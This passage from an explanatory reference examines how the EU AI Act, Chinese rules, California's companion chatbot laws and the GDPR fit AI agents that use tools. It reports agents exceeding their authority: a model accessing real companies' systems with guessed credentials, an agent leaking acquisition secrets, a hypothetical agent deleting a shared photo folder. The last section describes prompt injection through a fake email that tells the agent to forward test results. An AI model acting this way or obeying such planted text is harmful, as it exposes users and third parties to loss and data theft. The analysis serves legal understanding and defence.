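# Rules written for chatbots and how they fit AI agents

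## What changes for the law when a chatbot can act

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and using tools, with limited human involvement in each step. A tool is any software the agent can operate, such as an email account, a database, a browser or a payment service. Most agents run on the same kind of large language model as a chatbot. But an agent carries out part of the work itself, whereas a chatbot gives its answer to a person, who decides what to do.

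Many legal rules on AI assume a chatbot that only talks with a person. For example, they require a notice to that person, or depend on someone checking a result before relying on it. When the system can also book, delete or send things, some of these rules still work, but others miss the harm lawmakers had in mind. The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, has rules of both kinds. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

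### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a calendar on its own. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary program and gives it a list of tools, with a short description of each. Permissions limit what the agent can do with each tool. For example, it may be allowed to read a calendar but not change it, or to draft emails but send them only after the user clicks to approve. Memory is a store of notes and earlier results that the program feeds back to the model so that later steps can take account of earlier ones.

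The work then runs in a loop. The model receives the goal and writes a plan, or only a first step. It acts by writing a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details, such as "calendar, list events, Thursday". The surrounding program runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and so on until it marks the task as done or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

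Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe the same process as five features in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a compliance guide for companies that build agents. The features are planning, calling outside tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each, changing things outside the system, and adjusting to the results. They regard tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a bare language model. They treat independence as a matter of degree, since one agent may need confirmation for every action and another for none.

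Little has changed inside the model. It still produces text, but a program now often executes that text as a command, and much of the legal difficulty starts with this change.

### One request, followed through two systems

Suppose a consultant asks a chatbot to "move Thursday's meeting and tell the client". A chatbot without tools can ask which meeting and suggest wording for the message, but nothing happens outside the conversation until the consultant opens the calendar, picks a new time, reads the draft and sends it. The consultant can notice a mistake at any of these steps.

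An agent with access to the consultant's calendar and mailbox might proceed like this:

| What the agent does | Effect outside the conversation |
|---|---|
| Looks up Thursday's meetings | The calendar service hands over titles, places and the names of everyone invited |
| Searches the mailbox to work out who "the client" is | Messages that other people wrote enter the text the model works from |
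| Compares free slots and picks Friday at ten | The agent reads colleagues' schedules as well as the consultant's |
| Changes the calendar entry | The record changes, the calendar service notifies every invitee, and the old meeting room becomes free for others to book |
| Emails the client | Someone who never instructed the agent receives a message in the consultant's name and may rearrange a day around it |
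| Reads the client's reply, which asks for Monday | The loop starts again and the entry changes a second time |

The consultant asked for two things, but the agent's actions also sent notices to the other invitees and lost the room. The consultant had read nothing beforehand that mentioned either effect. If the agent picked the wrong meeting, the consultant can restore the entry, but perhaps not the room, and cannot take back what the client has read. The consultant is the user, the person who instructs the agent. The client is a third party, meaning anyone affected by an agent's action who did not instruct the agent.

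### Six levels of action

The effects a request can have depend on what the agent has permission to do. The scale below sorts systems by those permissions. It is specific to this reference, and no statute uses it.

- Level 0: the system answers, and a person does the rest.
- Level 1: it reads outside data, like a research agent that searches the web and a company's documents.
- Level 2: it changes files or records, like a coding agent that commits its work to a shared repository.
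- Level 3: it sends messages to others, which is as far as the meeting request goes.
- Level 4: it buys or contracts, as the scheduling agent would if it booked a paid room for Friday.
- Level 5: it pursues an open-ended goal unattended, for example "keep my client meetings in order this year".

Each case below is listed with the lowest level at which its rule stops working as intended. The levels do not measure danger. According to Nannini and colleagues, the law that applies to an agent depends on its field, the kind of outside action it takes and whose rights that action affects. The scale captures only the kind of action. A recruitment agent that reads and ranks applications stays at level 1, but it counts as a high-risk system, the category with the AI Act's strictest system-level duties. The scheduling agent works at level 3 but is probably not high-risk. Unlike the other levels, level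 5 adds time and an open goal rather than a new kind of tool.

### What rules for answering systems take for granted

Seven assumptions are worth testing against particular agents:

1. Output reaches the world through a human reader.
2. The user is the person whom the output affects.
3. The user supplies the data.
4. A person can check the output before anything happens.
5. The provider knows the system's purpose in advance.
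6. An assessor can judge risk output by output.
7. Harm begins after release.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study of the EU AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents do not fit regulation that treats AI systems as "static artifacts whose impact is necessarily mediated by human users". They find further premises in the Act itself: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly among known parties. In a shorter but more detailed article, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object that the Act's approach to privacy relies on developers gathering data at discrete moments for defined purposes, and that its approach to oversight relies on someone being able to halt or reverse an action. They also point to risks that arise only when agents interact, which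 checking outputs one at a time would miss because no single output is harmful.

Gardhouse and her co-authors call the Act's premises tacit. No article states them, so a critic has to show from the wording that a given rule depends on one, and the wording sometimes suggests otherwise. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, "input data" includes data "directly acquired by" the system, so the drafters did allow for a system that fetches its own material. Their definition of foreseeable misuse also covers interaction with other AI systems.

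The seventh assumption shows how much can depend on which part of the Act applies. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, asked lawyers and officials whether the Act covers such a model before release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called the Act "product legislation" built on concepts such as placing on the market, and saw no clear consensus on models still in testing. The Commission answered that providers of advanced models have duties "across the entire lifecycle of the model". Both positions have a basis in the Act, because lawmakers wrote it in layers.

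### A product-safety law with later additions

The AI Act was drafted mainly for products with a defined use, although people sometimes describe it as a law for chatbots that agents have since overtaken. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's timeline, some nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission modelled the proposal on the law on machinery, toys and medical devices. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* states that a system's high-risk status would depend on its intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation". Providers would assess a high-risk system before selling it and reassess it after a substantial modification. A separate and much lighter title on transparency covered systems that interact with humans, and there the drafters did have something like a conversation in mind.

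General-purpose systems fitted this design badly, and member states first responded by leaving them out. Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, a running record of the negotiations, includes a compromise text from late 2021 by Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member-state governments. The text said that systems with generally applicable functions, such as "question answering" and translation, have no intended purpose under the law, so selling one would trigger no duties. On a plain reading, this would have exempted the later ChatGPT unless someone put it to a high-risk use.

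The legal scholar Lilian Edwards objected, in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that excluding general-purpose systems freed the large suppliers who control the training data and the model, while leaving duties with customers who could not inspect either. France, the next chair, brought these systems back in if they might serve high-risk uses. The Czech chair kept them in but left the Commission to specify later how the requirements would apply. The US government warned against burdening the suppliers, who may know little about how others use their systems. Both Edwards and the US government had a point, because one party controlled the technology and another knew how it was used. Agents make this problem worse, since yet another party may choose the tools.

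The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared, and left the Czech wording on general-purpose systems unchanged. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the chatbot's popularity surprised legislators. They say that the European Parliament's text of June 2023 was the first draft to address general-purpose AI fully, and that negotiators settled the matter only on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. They call the result a hybrid in which most provisions still concern product safety, standards and consumer protection.

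The Act contains duties for products with a defined use, transparency duties written partly with conversations in mind, and duties for general-purpose models, which were added late. All three may apply to an agent at once, and where they fit it poorly, the reasons may differ.

### Does the Act cover agents, and who answers for them?

The Act does not define an agent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, rewrote the definition of a "safety component" and added definitions for small and mid-sized companies, but did not add one for agents. Whether the Act applies to an agent therefore depends on the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The system must be machine-based and work "with varying levels of autonomy", and it may adapt after deployment. It must also infer from its input what to produce in pursuit of its objectives, whether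 or not anyone has stated them. The definition gives examples of outputs after the words "such as", among them content and decisions, and requires that outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments".

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, European Commission officials write that agents are not a separate category, but that the definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". They describe their views as "only preliminary". Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later put agents "mainly" under the rules for general-purpose AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’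 as general-purpose AI systems*).

The Commission has the better case on the wording. Nannini and colleagues go through Article 3(1) element by element and conclude that an agent satisfies all of it. A request to a calendar tool is an output, and it influences a virtual environment when a program executes it. The words "such as" also leave the list of outputs open. But this establishes only that the Act's duties apply to agents, and a duty that applies can still be of little use.

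The European Commission lists some duties that already apply to agents: the bans on harmful manipulation and, since 2 August 2026, transparency rules for agents that interact with people or generate content. The requirements for high-risk systems follow in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The law does consider what a system can do at least at the level of the underlying model, where autonomy and tool use can already be factors in designating a model as one with "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider.

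The Act divides these duties among three main roles. In the consultant's case they might fall like this:

- The model provider is the AI company that develops the general-purpose AI model, one that can do many distinct tasks and that others can build into many products.
- The system provider is the software firm that builds the scheduling agent on that model and sells it under its own name. This firm also specifies the intended purpose, in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.
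- The deployer is the consultancy, which uses the agent under its own authority.

One company can hold more than one role, and there may be no deployer at all. If the consultant uses the agent at home to move a dentist's appointment, the Act's exception for personal, non-professional use applies. The client has none of these roles, and neither does the company that only runs the calendar service, although the action takes effect on its machines.

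Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap in knowledge between model providers, who have the most technical expertise, and system providers and deployers, who know the setting where the agent is used. A model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only after someone connects the model to particular tools.

### Three causes of misfit

A rule may fit an agent badly because the agent acts, because it is general-purpose, or because it runs for a long time unattended. Advanced agents often have all three properties, so it is easy to blame the wrong one. A simple way to find the cause is to imagine the same system without one of the properties and see whether the problem remains.

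An agent that only pays approved invoices takes actions, but a law based on intended purpose works reasonably well for it because everyone knows what it is for. A plain chatbot takes no actions, yet it caused trouble for the same law as early as 2021, when Slovenia's negotiators could find no intended purpose in a system that answers questions on any subject. An agent that only monitors a data feed for months has a single task and changes no records, but a check before release becomes a weaker guide to its behavior as its memory fills with untested material.

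Whether or not agents need new rules, the cause of a problem limits which remedies will work. Requiring a person to click before each payment addresses a system's ability to act, but it doesn't help a regulator determine what a general-purpose agent is for. When an agent runs for several months, the requirement works only if someone is still there to read what they are approving.

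## Two laws written for chat services: China's 2023 measures and California's companion chatbot act

The assumption that AI output affects the world through a human reader is clearest in laws written for chat services. China's 2023 rules on generative AI deal mainly with content that people read, hear or watch. California's 2025 act on companion chatbots deals with how a conversation affects the person having it. An agent can do real damage through its actions without producing any text that breaks either law.

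### China: the provider answers for content

Seven Chinese central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Article 2 covers services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public fall outside the rules.

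Article 9 of China's measures makes providers responsible as producers of online information content. A provider is therefore responsible for a chatbot's text roughly as a publisher is for an article, even though a user asked for the text. Providers include firms that offer generative AI through an API.

Most of the provider's other duties concern training data and generated content. The provider must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and work to improve the data's accuracy and diversity. It must label generated images and video. When it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating or transmitting the content, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. It must also run an easy-to-use complaints portal and publish its time limits for replying.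 Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people also need a security assessment and an algorithm filing.

### A deleted folder under the Chinese rules

Suppose a user tells an assistant app to "cancel whatever I'm not using and clear out old files". The agent cancels a backup subscription and deletes a folder the user shares with a sister. The folder held the only copies of some family photos. The agent then reports, accurately and politely, that it has cancelled one subscription and deleted one folder.

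If a company offers this app to the public in China, the Interim Measures apply, because the app also generates text. But the individual duties fit the incident unevenly:

| Duty | What it means for the deleted folder |
|---|---|
| Lawful, good-quality training data (Articles 7 and 8) | Applies in full to the model, but a model trained on lawful data can still pick the wrong folder |
| No prohibited content (Article 4) | Applies, and the agent complied |
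| Respect for other people's rights (Article 4) | Might cover the sister's loss through its general wording, although the interests it lists are ones such as health, reputation and privacy |
| Agreement with the user (Article 9) | Applies, but the rules do not settle who bears the loss |
| Labels on generated content (Article 12) | Has nothing to attach to, since nobody can label a missing folder |
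| Safe and stable service (Article 13) | Arguable, because "safe" could cover a wrongful deletion, but the stated aim is users' normal access to the service |
| Stopping and removing illegal content (Article 14) | Has nothing to attach to |
| Complaints (Article 15) | Applies, and the sister can complain too, but the provider only has to handle the complaint and report the outcome |

Arguing that the delete command is itself generated content, because the model wrote it as text, does little to close the gap. The provider's duty under Article 14 begins when it discovers illegal content, and an instruction to delete a customer's folder is not illegal on its face. Removing the text of the command afterwards also will not bring the photos back.

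Article 14 applies to conduct in one situation, when a provider discovers that a user is engaging in illegal activities through the service. The provider must then respond, for example by limiting functions or suspending the account. This would cover a user who tells an agent to break into someone's mailbox, but it doesn't cover an agent that makes a mistake for an honest user.

The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public, so they would not apply if an employer built the same agent just for its own staff. Those staff would lose even the complaints portal. Many agents are used this way inside companies.

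### California: a law about relationships

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its definition of artificial intelligence closely resembles the EU AI Act's and so covers agents too. But the act applies only to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems with a natural-language interface that give adaptive, human-like responses, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions.

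California's act excludes three kinds of bot: those used only for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance, internal research or productivity; video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health; and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

The word "only" in the first exclusion can rule out general assistants. An app that organizes files but also discusses its user's divorce, and remembers it the next week, is not used only for productivity. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned before the governor signed the bill that it might cover virtual assistants and website chatbots. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) also reads the definition as depending on what a chatbot can do, whether or not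 a company designed it for companionship.

However, none of these capabilities involves tools, so a developer can give a friendly chatbot permission to delete files without changing its status under SB 243. The act may no longer cover the chatbot if the developer removes its small talk and its memory of past conversations, even though it can still delete files.

### The same deletion under California's duties

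Assume that the assistant app is friendly enough to count as a companion chatbot. Its operator, the company that makes it available in California, must tell users that it is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The user here knows that already, so the duty requires nothing further. The sister never interacts with the app, and the operator owes her no notice. (The EU has its own duty to disclose AI, with different wording.)

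The operator must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and publish its details. Without a protocol, the chatbot may not engage with users. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. This duty applies to the app, but a request to delete old files does not trigger a referral.

When an operator knows a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to disclose that the user is interacting with AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and send a reminder at least every three hours of continuing interaction. The reminder tells the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The reminder requirement is hard to apply outside a conversation. If an agent sorts files for four hours while a teenager sleeps, it is unclear whether the interaction is continuing, and the teenager does not need a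 reminder to take a break.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow. The report does not cover wrongful deletions. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. But the user who lost the photos has no claim under the act, because the operator performed all of its duties.

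### Is a narrow law defective?

In defense of both laws, lawmakers never meant them for lost photos. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written before the final vote, the bill was meant to address emotional manipulation, particularly in how chatbots respond to self-harm and suicidal thoughts. China's government wanted to control unlawful content and make someone responsible for it. These harms remain when a chatbot gains tools. For example, a companion app that can book restaurants may still deepen a lonely teenager's dependence on it.

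Complying with SB 243 also does not release an operator from any other legal obligation, so the user could still bring a claim for breach of contract, for instance. In China, the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. According to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026), the opinion clarifies fault, platform liability and the burden of proof on the basis of existing laws, including the Civil Code. A court may be able to use such rules to deal with a deleted folder, without applying a law about content to something it wasn't written for.

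*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) is much more critical of existing frameworks. It compares how eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks define agentic AI, and checks those definitions against six developers' technical documentation. It concludes that the rules are both too broad and too narrow because they leave out what gives an agent its autonomy: its instructions, its permissions, the code that runs it in a loop and the barriers that isolate it from other systems. The sample included neither the Interim Measures nor SB 243, but part of the criticism applies to them too. California's definition may cover a harmless general chatbot without addressing whether a system has permission to delete anything.

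Still, this objection is serious only for a law meant to govern agents, and SB 243 is not one. Adding rules on file permissions to a suicide-prevention statute would probably make it less effective. Its narrow scope is sensible as long as some other rule covers what an agent does. Contract claims and court guidance are weak at prevention, though, because they mostly apply after a loss. It would be better for the agent to ask before it deletes a shared folder, or to keep a copy for a month.

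The defense is less convincing for China, whose Interim Measures cover generative AI services in general and could be taken for the country's main law on them. But Article 16 directs government departments to write further rules for different types and grades of service, so the drafters did not consider the rules complete.

### What China has issued on agents

In spring 2026 Chinese authorities dealt with conversation and action in two separate documents. The one on conversation, a set of interim measures on humanlike AI services, came out in April. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft *Interim Measures for Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2025) had defined these as services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication style to interact emotionally with people. The final version bans virtual partner services for minors and requires parental consent for children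 under 14, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from the newsletter aisafetychina. It does not cover customer service bots or workplace assistants, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026).

Before these rules took effect on 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba responded by moving to disable custom agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps, according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026). The word "agents" can be misleading here, because the rules targeted the humanlike way these products interact with people, regardless of whether they could operate tools.

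On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued Implementation Opinions on agents, which address what AI systems do. The Opinions define agents as systems that can autonomously perceive, remember, make decisions, interact and execute tasks. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributed privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control to agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions. This diagnosis differs from the one behind the 2023 rules, because an agent can cause all of these problems without producing unlawful content.

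The most relevant passage is item 6 in the full translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. It calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization and those the agent may make alone. Users should keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent should stay within what the user authorized. For the deleted folder, the right question is whether "clear out old files" authorized the agent to delete something that the user shared with a sister.

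Other items also concern actions, calling for tools that can block prohibited agent behavior and recover from it, verifiable records of what agents do in important settings, and closer security management of programming interfaces and extension tools. The document's requirements address the permissions and connections that Osmond and Jego, who published five weeks earlier, say regulators neglect. They would probably still dislike its definition, which describes agents in terms borrowed from human thought. Item 5 still covers content, requiring agents' behavior to conform to mainstream social values.

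The Opinions are a policy program, and so far they have done more to shift official attention to permissions and actions than to change binding duties. Item 6 does not assign any particular decision to one of its three groups, and it carries no penalty. Under item 11, regulators will decide which uses are permissible in sensitive sectors and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. The document treats everyday entertainment and office work as lower-risk and leaves them to self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An assistant that tidies a user's files would most likely fall into this lower-risk group. Item 11 mentions potential impact as well as the field of use, so a regulator could treat irreversible deletion more strictly but isn't required to.

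More detailed documents have followed, and some were already in progress:

- **Security standards.** The national cybersecurity standards committee consulted on guidelines for agents like OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026). A second consultation, on security requirements for agent interaction, opened on 29 July, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026).
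- **Identity.** In June China adopted its first national standard for connecting agents to one another, which gives them a kind of digital ID card (Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*).
- **Risk guidance.** Version 3.0 of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September, pays closer attention to agents. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that it is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.
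- **Industry pledges.** Internet companies signed a pact on agents and personal information in July (TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026)). In November twenty organizations, led by a research institute under the industry ministry, launched a broader one. Its eight commitments include security and user protection, but also faster deployment of agents in industry (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026)).

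China may still adopt binding rules for agents. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation. For now, China has binding rules for emotional conversation and mostly guidance for agents' actions, although general laws on data and cybersecurity still apply.

### Have US states widened their definitions?

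*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve US states that had passed companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York's duties resemble California's, but its notices every three hours go to users of all ages. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* puts New York's maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

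The laws differ most in whom they cover. Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* identifies three approaches. The broadest, used in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, covers any conversational AI service open to the public that primarily simulates human conversation, even if it is not a companion. This includes many more chatbots but still seems to exclude agents that mainly carry out tasks.

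California amended its act in September 2026, mainly through SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. SB 1119 keeps the definition of a companion chatbot but replaces SB 243's special duties toward minors with a longer list, most of which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Another bill, on customer service chatbots, was still awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September (Tobey and colleagues, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

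The same article describes two bills that limit what AI may do, each in a single field. One would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The other would bar healthcare providers from using AI to independently perform certain clinical functions that require a license. Both had passed the legislature and were waiting for the governor's decision. They suggest California's lawmakers prefer to regulate automated actions by sector and limit the chatbot law to conversation.

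Adam's Law nevertheless comes close to regulating tools in one provision. An operator that allows child users must assess risks, including foreseeable financial harm to a child, before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an update is a substantial modification if it materially changes what the chatbot can do. Connecting a companion chatbot to a payment service would very likely qualify, so the operator would also have to consider what the chatbot might buy. However, the duty protects only children and does not apply when an employer offers the chatbot exclusively to its own staff.

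## An agent that reads a mailbox: data protection

China's measures and California's SB 243 mainly concern what a system tells its user. An agent can harm people before it tells its user anything, by reading what they wrote to someone else. The main European law on this is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost any handling of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Searching, storing and sending all count as "processing", with or without AI. The AI Act leaves the processing of personal data mostly to the GDPR. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

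The GDPR therefore applies to agents even though it doesn't mention them. But several of its rules require a company to know in advance which data a system will use and why, and an agent often decides this only while it is working.

### One appointment, many people

Suppose a user tells an assistant to "find me a dermatologist next week and send them what they need". The assistant has access to the user's email, calendar and files. It searches the mailbox for a referral, looks for a free morning, finds an insurance card and fills in a clinic's booking form. In doing so it processes information about:

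- the user, whose symptoms, insurance number and schedule it needs
- the family doctor who wrote the referral letter
- the user's sister, who once described her own skin cancer in an email
- colleagues and a child, whose meetings and school events are in the calendar
- a friend whose message about a divorce came up in the search because it also mentioned a rash

Only the user chose to deal with the AI. A chatbot can also receive other people's data, for example if the user pastes in the sister's email, but then the user has selected that email. The agent opens it because it matched a search, and the user may never find out. So the assumption that the user supplies the data fails at level 1, before the agent has booked anything.

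A company that obtains personal data from a source other than the person concerned must normally inform that person. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO stresses that this duty applies even to organizations with no direct relationship to the person. It calls processing data without informing the person "invisible processing", which can prevent people from using their rights.

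However, a notice to the sister might reveal that the user is seeing a dermatologist. The GDPR makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepts in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that this exception can apply to web scraping. An assistant's provider would probably try to rely on the exception too.

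### Specific purposes and necessary data

Under purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Someone who pastes a referral letter into a chatbot and asks what it means has set a narrow purpose. An agent's provider, however, has to state a purpose before it knows what users will request. "Helping with your tasks" covers a request about the dermatologist, but also everything else in the mailbox. The ICO warns against purposes broad enough to cover all potential operations, and expects a clear purpose for data a system collects while running as well as during development.

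Data minimization limits processing to what the purpose requires. With a chatbot, the user does much of the minimizing by deciding what to paste. An agent often has to open an email to find out whether it is relevant. A human secretary has the same problem but, unlike many agents, doesn't usually copy each opened letter to an outside company's servers.

Organizations and experts that the ICO consulted disagreed about the remedy. Many wanted users or organizations to choose upfront what an agent may access for a specific purpose, and some suggested widening access once the system had proved reliable. Others preferred broad access from the start because more context produces better and more personal results. The ICO is closer to the first group. It says an organization should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. For the appointment, the agent could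 search only for messages from the family doctor. The drawback of such strict minimization is that the agent would miss the sister's cancer, which a dermatologist might well want to know about.

The GDPR gives stricter protection to "special categories" of data, which include health data. An agent may come across health data during an unrelated task. For example, an agent asked only to clear Thursday's calendar could infer from a hospital reminder that the user is having chemotherapy. The ICO expects organizations to assess this possibility. They must then either have a valid legal basis and tell people about it, or consider technical limits on such inferences.

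### Assessing the risk in advance

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the planned processing, examines whether it is necessary and sets out how to reduce the risks. A company can do this for a simple chatbot without predicting what users will paste, because the data always goes from the user to the model and back. With an agent, the data's path changes with each request, since the agent may open a tax return to find an insurance number, or send the user's address to a mapping service to estimate travel time.

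Gardhouse and colleagues argue that data protection impact assessments assume that processing is fairly stable and that updates follow clearly identifiable changes. The GDPR does require a review when the risk changes, but an agent can start using data in a new way without anyone at the company noticing. Gardhouse and colleagues think assessments of agents work best when companies keep revising them. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to use the provider's information in their assessments, but doesn't explicitly call for ongoing revision.

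This seems to be more a problem of method than of law. Even if a company cannot list every step an agent will take, it can list which data the agent can open, which outside services the agent can contact and what the agent can send, and then assess the worst combination of these.

### Who is the controller?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, who decides why and how personal data is processed. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and must follow the controller's documented instructions. If a clinic's receptionist pastes a patient's letter into a chatbot that the clinic has licensed for this work, the clinic is normally the controller and the chatbot company is its processor.

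If the clinic uses an agent instead, the letter may pass through the agent's vendor, the company that runs the model, the mail host and a booking platform. Suppose the letter is a scan, and the agent uploads it to an online text-recognition service that nobody at the clinic has heard of. A processor needs the controller's authorization before it brings in another processor, but here the agent chose the service itself, in seconds. It is unclear whether the clinic's general instruction to handle bookings covered the upload.

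The ICO lists the division of these roles as one of the novel risks of agentic AI. It says the agent itself cannot be responsible because it is not a legal entity. Companies may lack full control over an agent's behavior, but they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. The EDPB wants a case-by-case analysis of roles in web scraping, and agents will probably need one too.

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, such as a user at home booking an appointment. The exemption does not extend to companies that provide the means for those activities.

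### When does an agent make a decision about someone?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent. The UK relaxed its version in 2025, but people there must still be able to learn of important automated decisions, contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

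A chatbot that suggests which patient a clinic should see first usually leaves the decision to a receptionist, but Article 22 can still apply if the receptionist contributes little. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score is itself a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. An agent that books a routine appointment for its user is unlikely to fall under Article 22. But the article could apply if the clinic's own agent reads the request and turns the patient away, delaying treatment. In their table of common agents, Nannini and colleagues similarly attach Article 22 to recruitment agents, which rank applicants, but not to sales agents that schedule meetings.

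Agents also divide decisions into small steps. The clinic's agent might classify the request as cosmetic, place it in a slower queue and let it lapse when no appointment becomes free. None of these steps looks like a refusal, yet the patient doesn't see a doctor. A receptionist who approves only the last step may not have reviewed the classification that determined the outcome.

### Information that belongs in one setting

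An agent can have a legitimate reason to read something and still pass it to the wrong person. In her theory of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared.

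Gardhouse and colleagues apply the theory to a medical appointment. The agent may need to give the healthcare provider the user's name and medical history, but it should not share financial information such as a bank statement. Sharing that same statement would be appropriate in a mortgage application.

The sister's cancer is a harder case. Patients routinely tell doctors about illnesses in the family, so telling the dermatologist that a sibling had melanoma would follow the norms of medicine. Forwarding her email would not, because it may also contain her prognosis and her worries about money. Typing her name and diagnosis into a form that a booking company stores would also be wrong. Permission to read the mailbox doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it controls what the agent can open, not where the information goes next. With a chatbot, the user decides what to share and usually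 knows what a sister would mind.

Gardhouse and colleagues cite two incidents that show how agents change the data protection problem. In 2021 the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda leaked its training data, revealing users' names and home addresses in its conversations. In 2025 a startup's agent looked up confidential information about a possible company acquisition and shared it with an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that separate agents for scheduling, finance and browsing may each handle data properly while the company that runs all three combines the data.

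### Instructions from the wrong person

A mailbox also contains text from strangers, and some of it may be meant for the agent. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. This works because the user's request and the email both reach the language model as text, and the model does not reliably separate what it should obey from what it should only read. For example, a fake clinic confirmation might contain an instruction for any assistant to forward recent test results to another address.

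If a user pastes this message into a chatbot without tools, the worst result is a bad answer. An agent that can read private files and send messages can send those files to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need the user's password, since the user has already given the agent access. The assumption that instructions come from the user fails here.

The AI Act deals with attacks on high-risk systems in Article 15(5), part of an article that also covers accuracy and robustness. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provision then names particular attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate:

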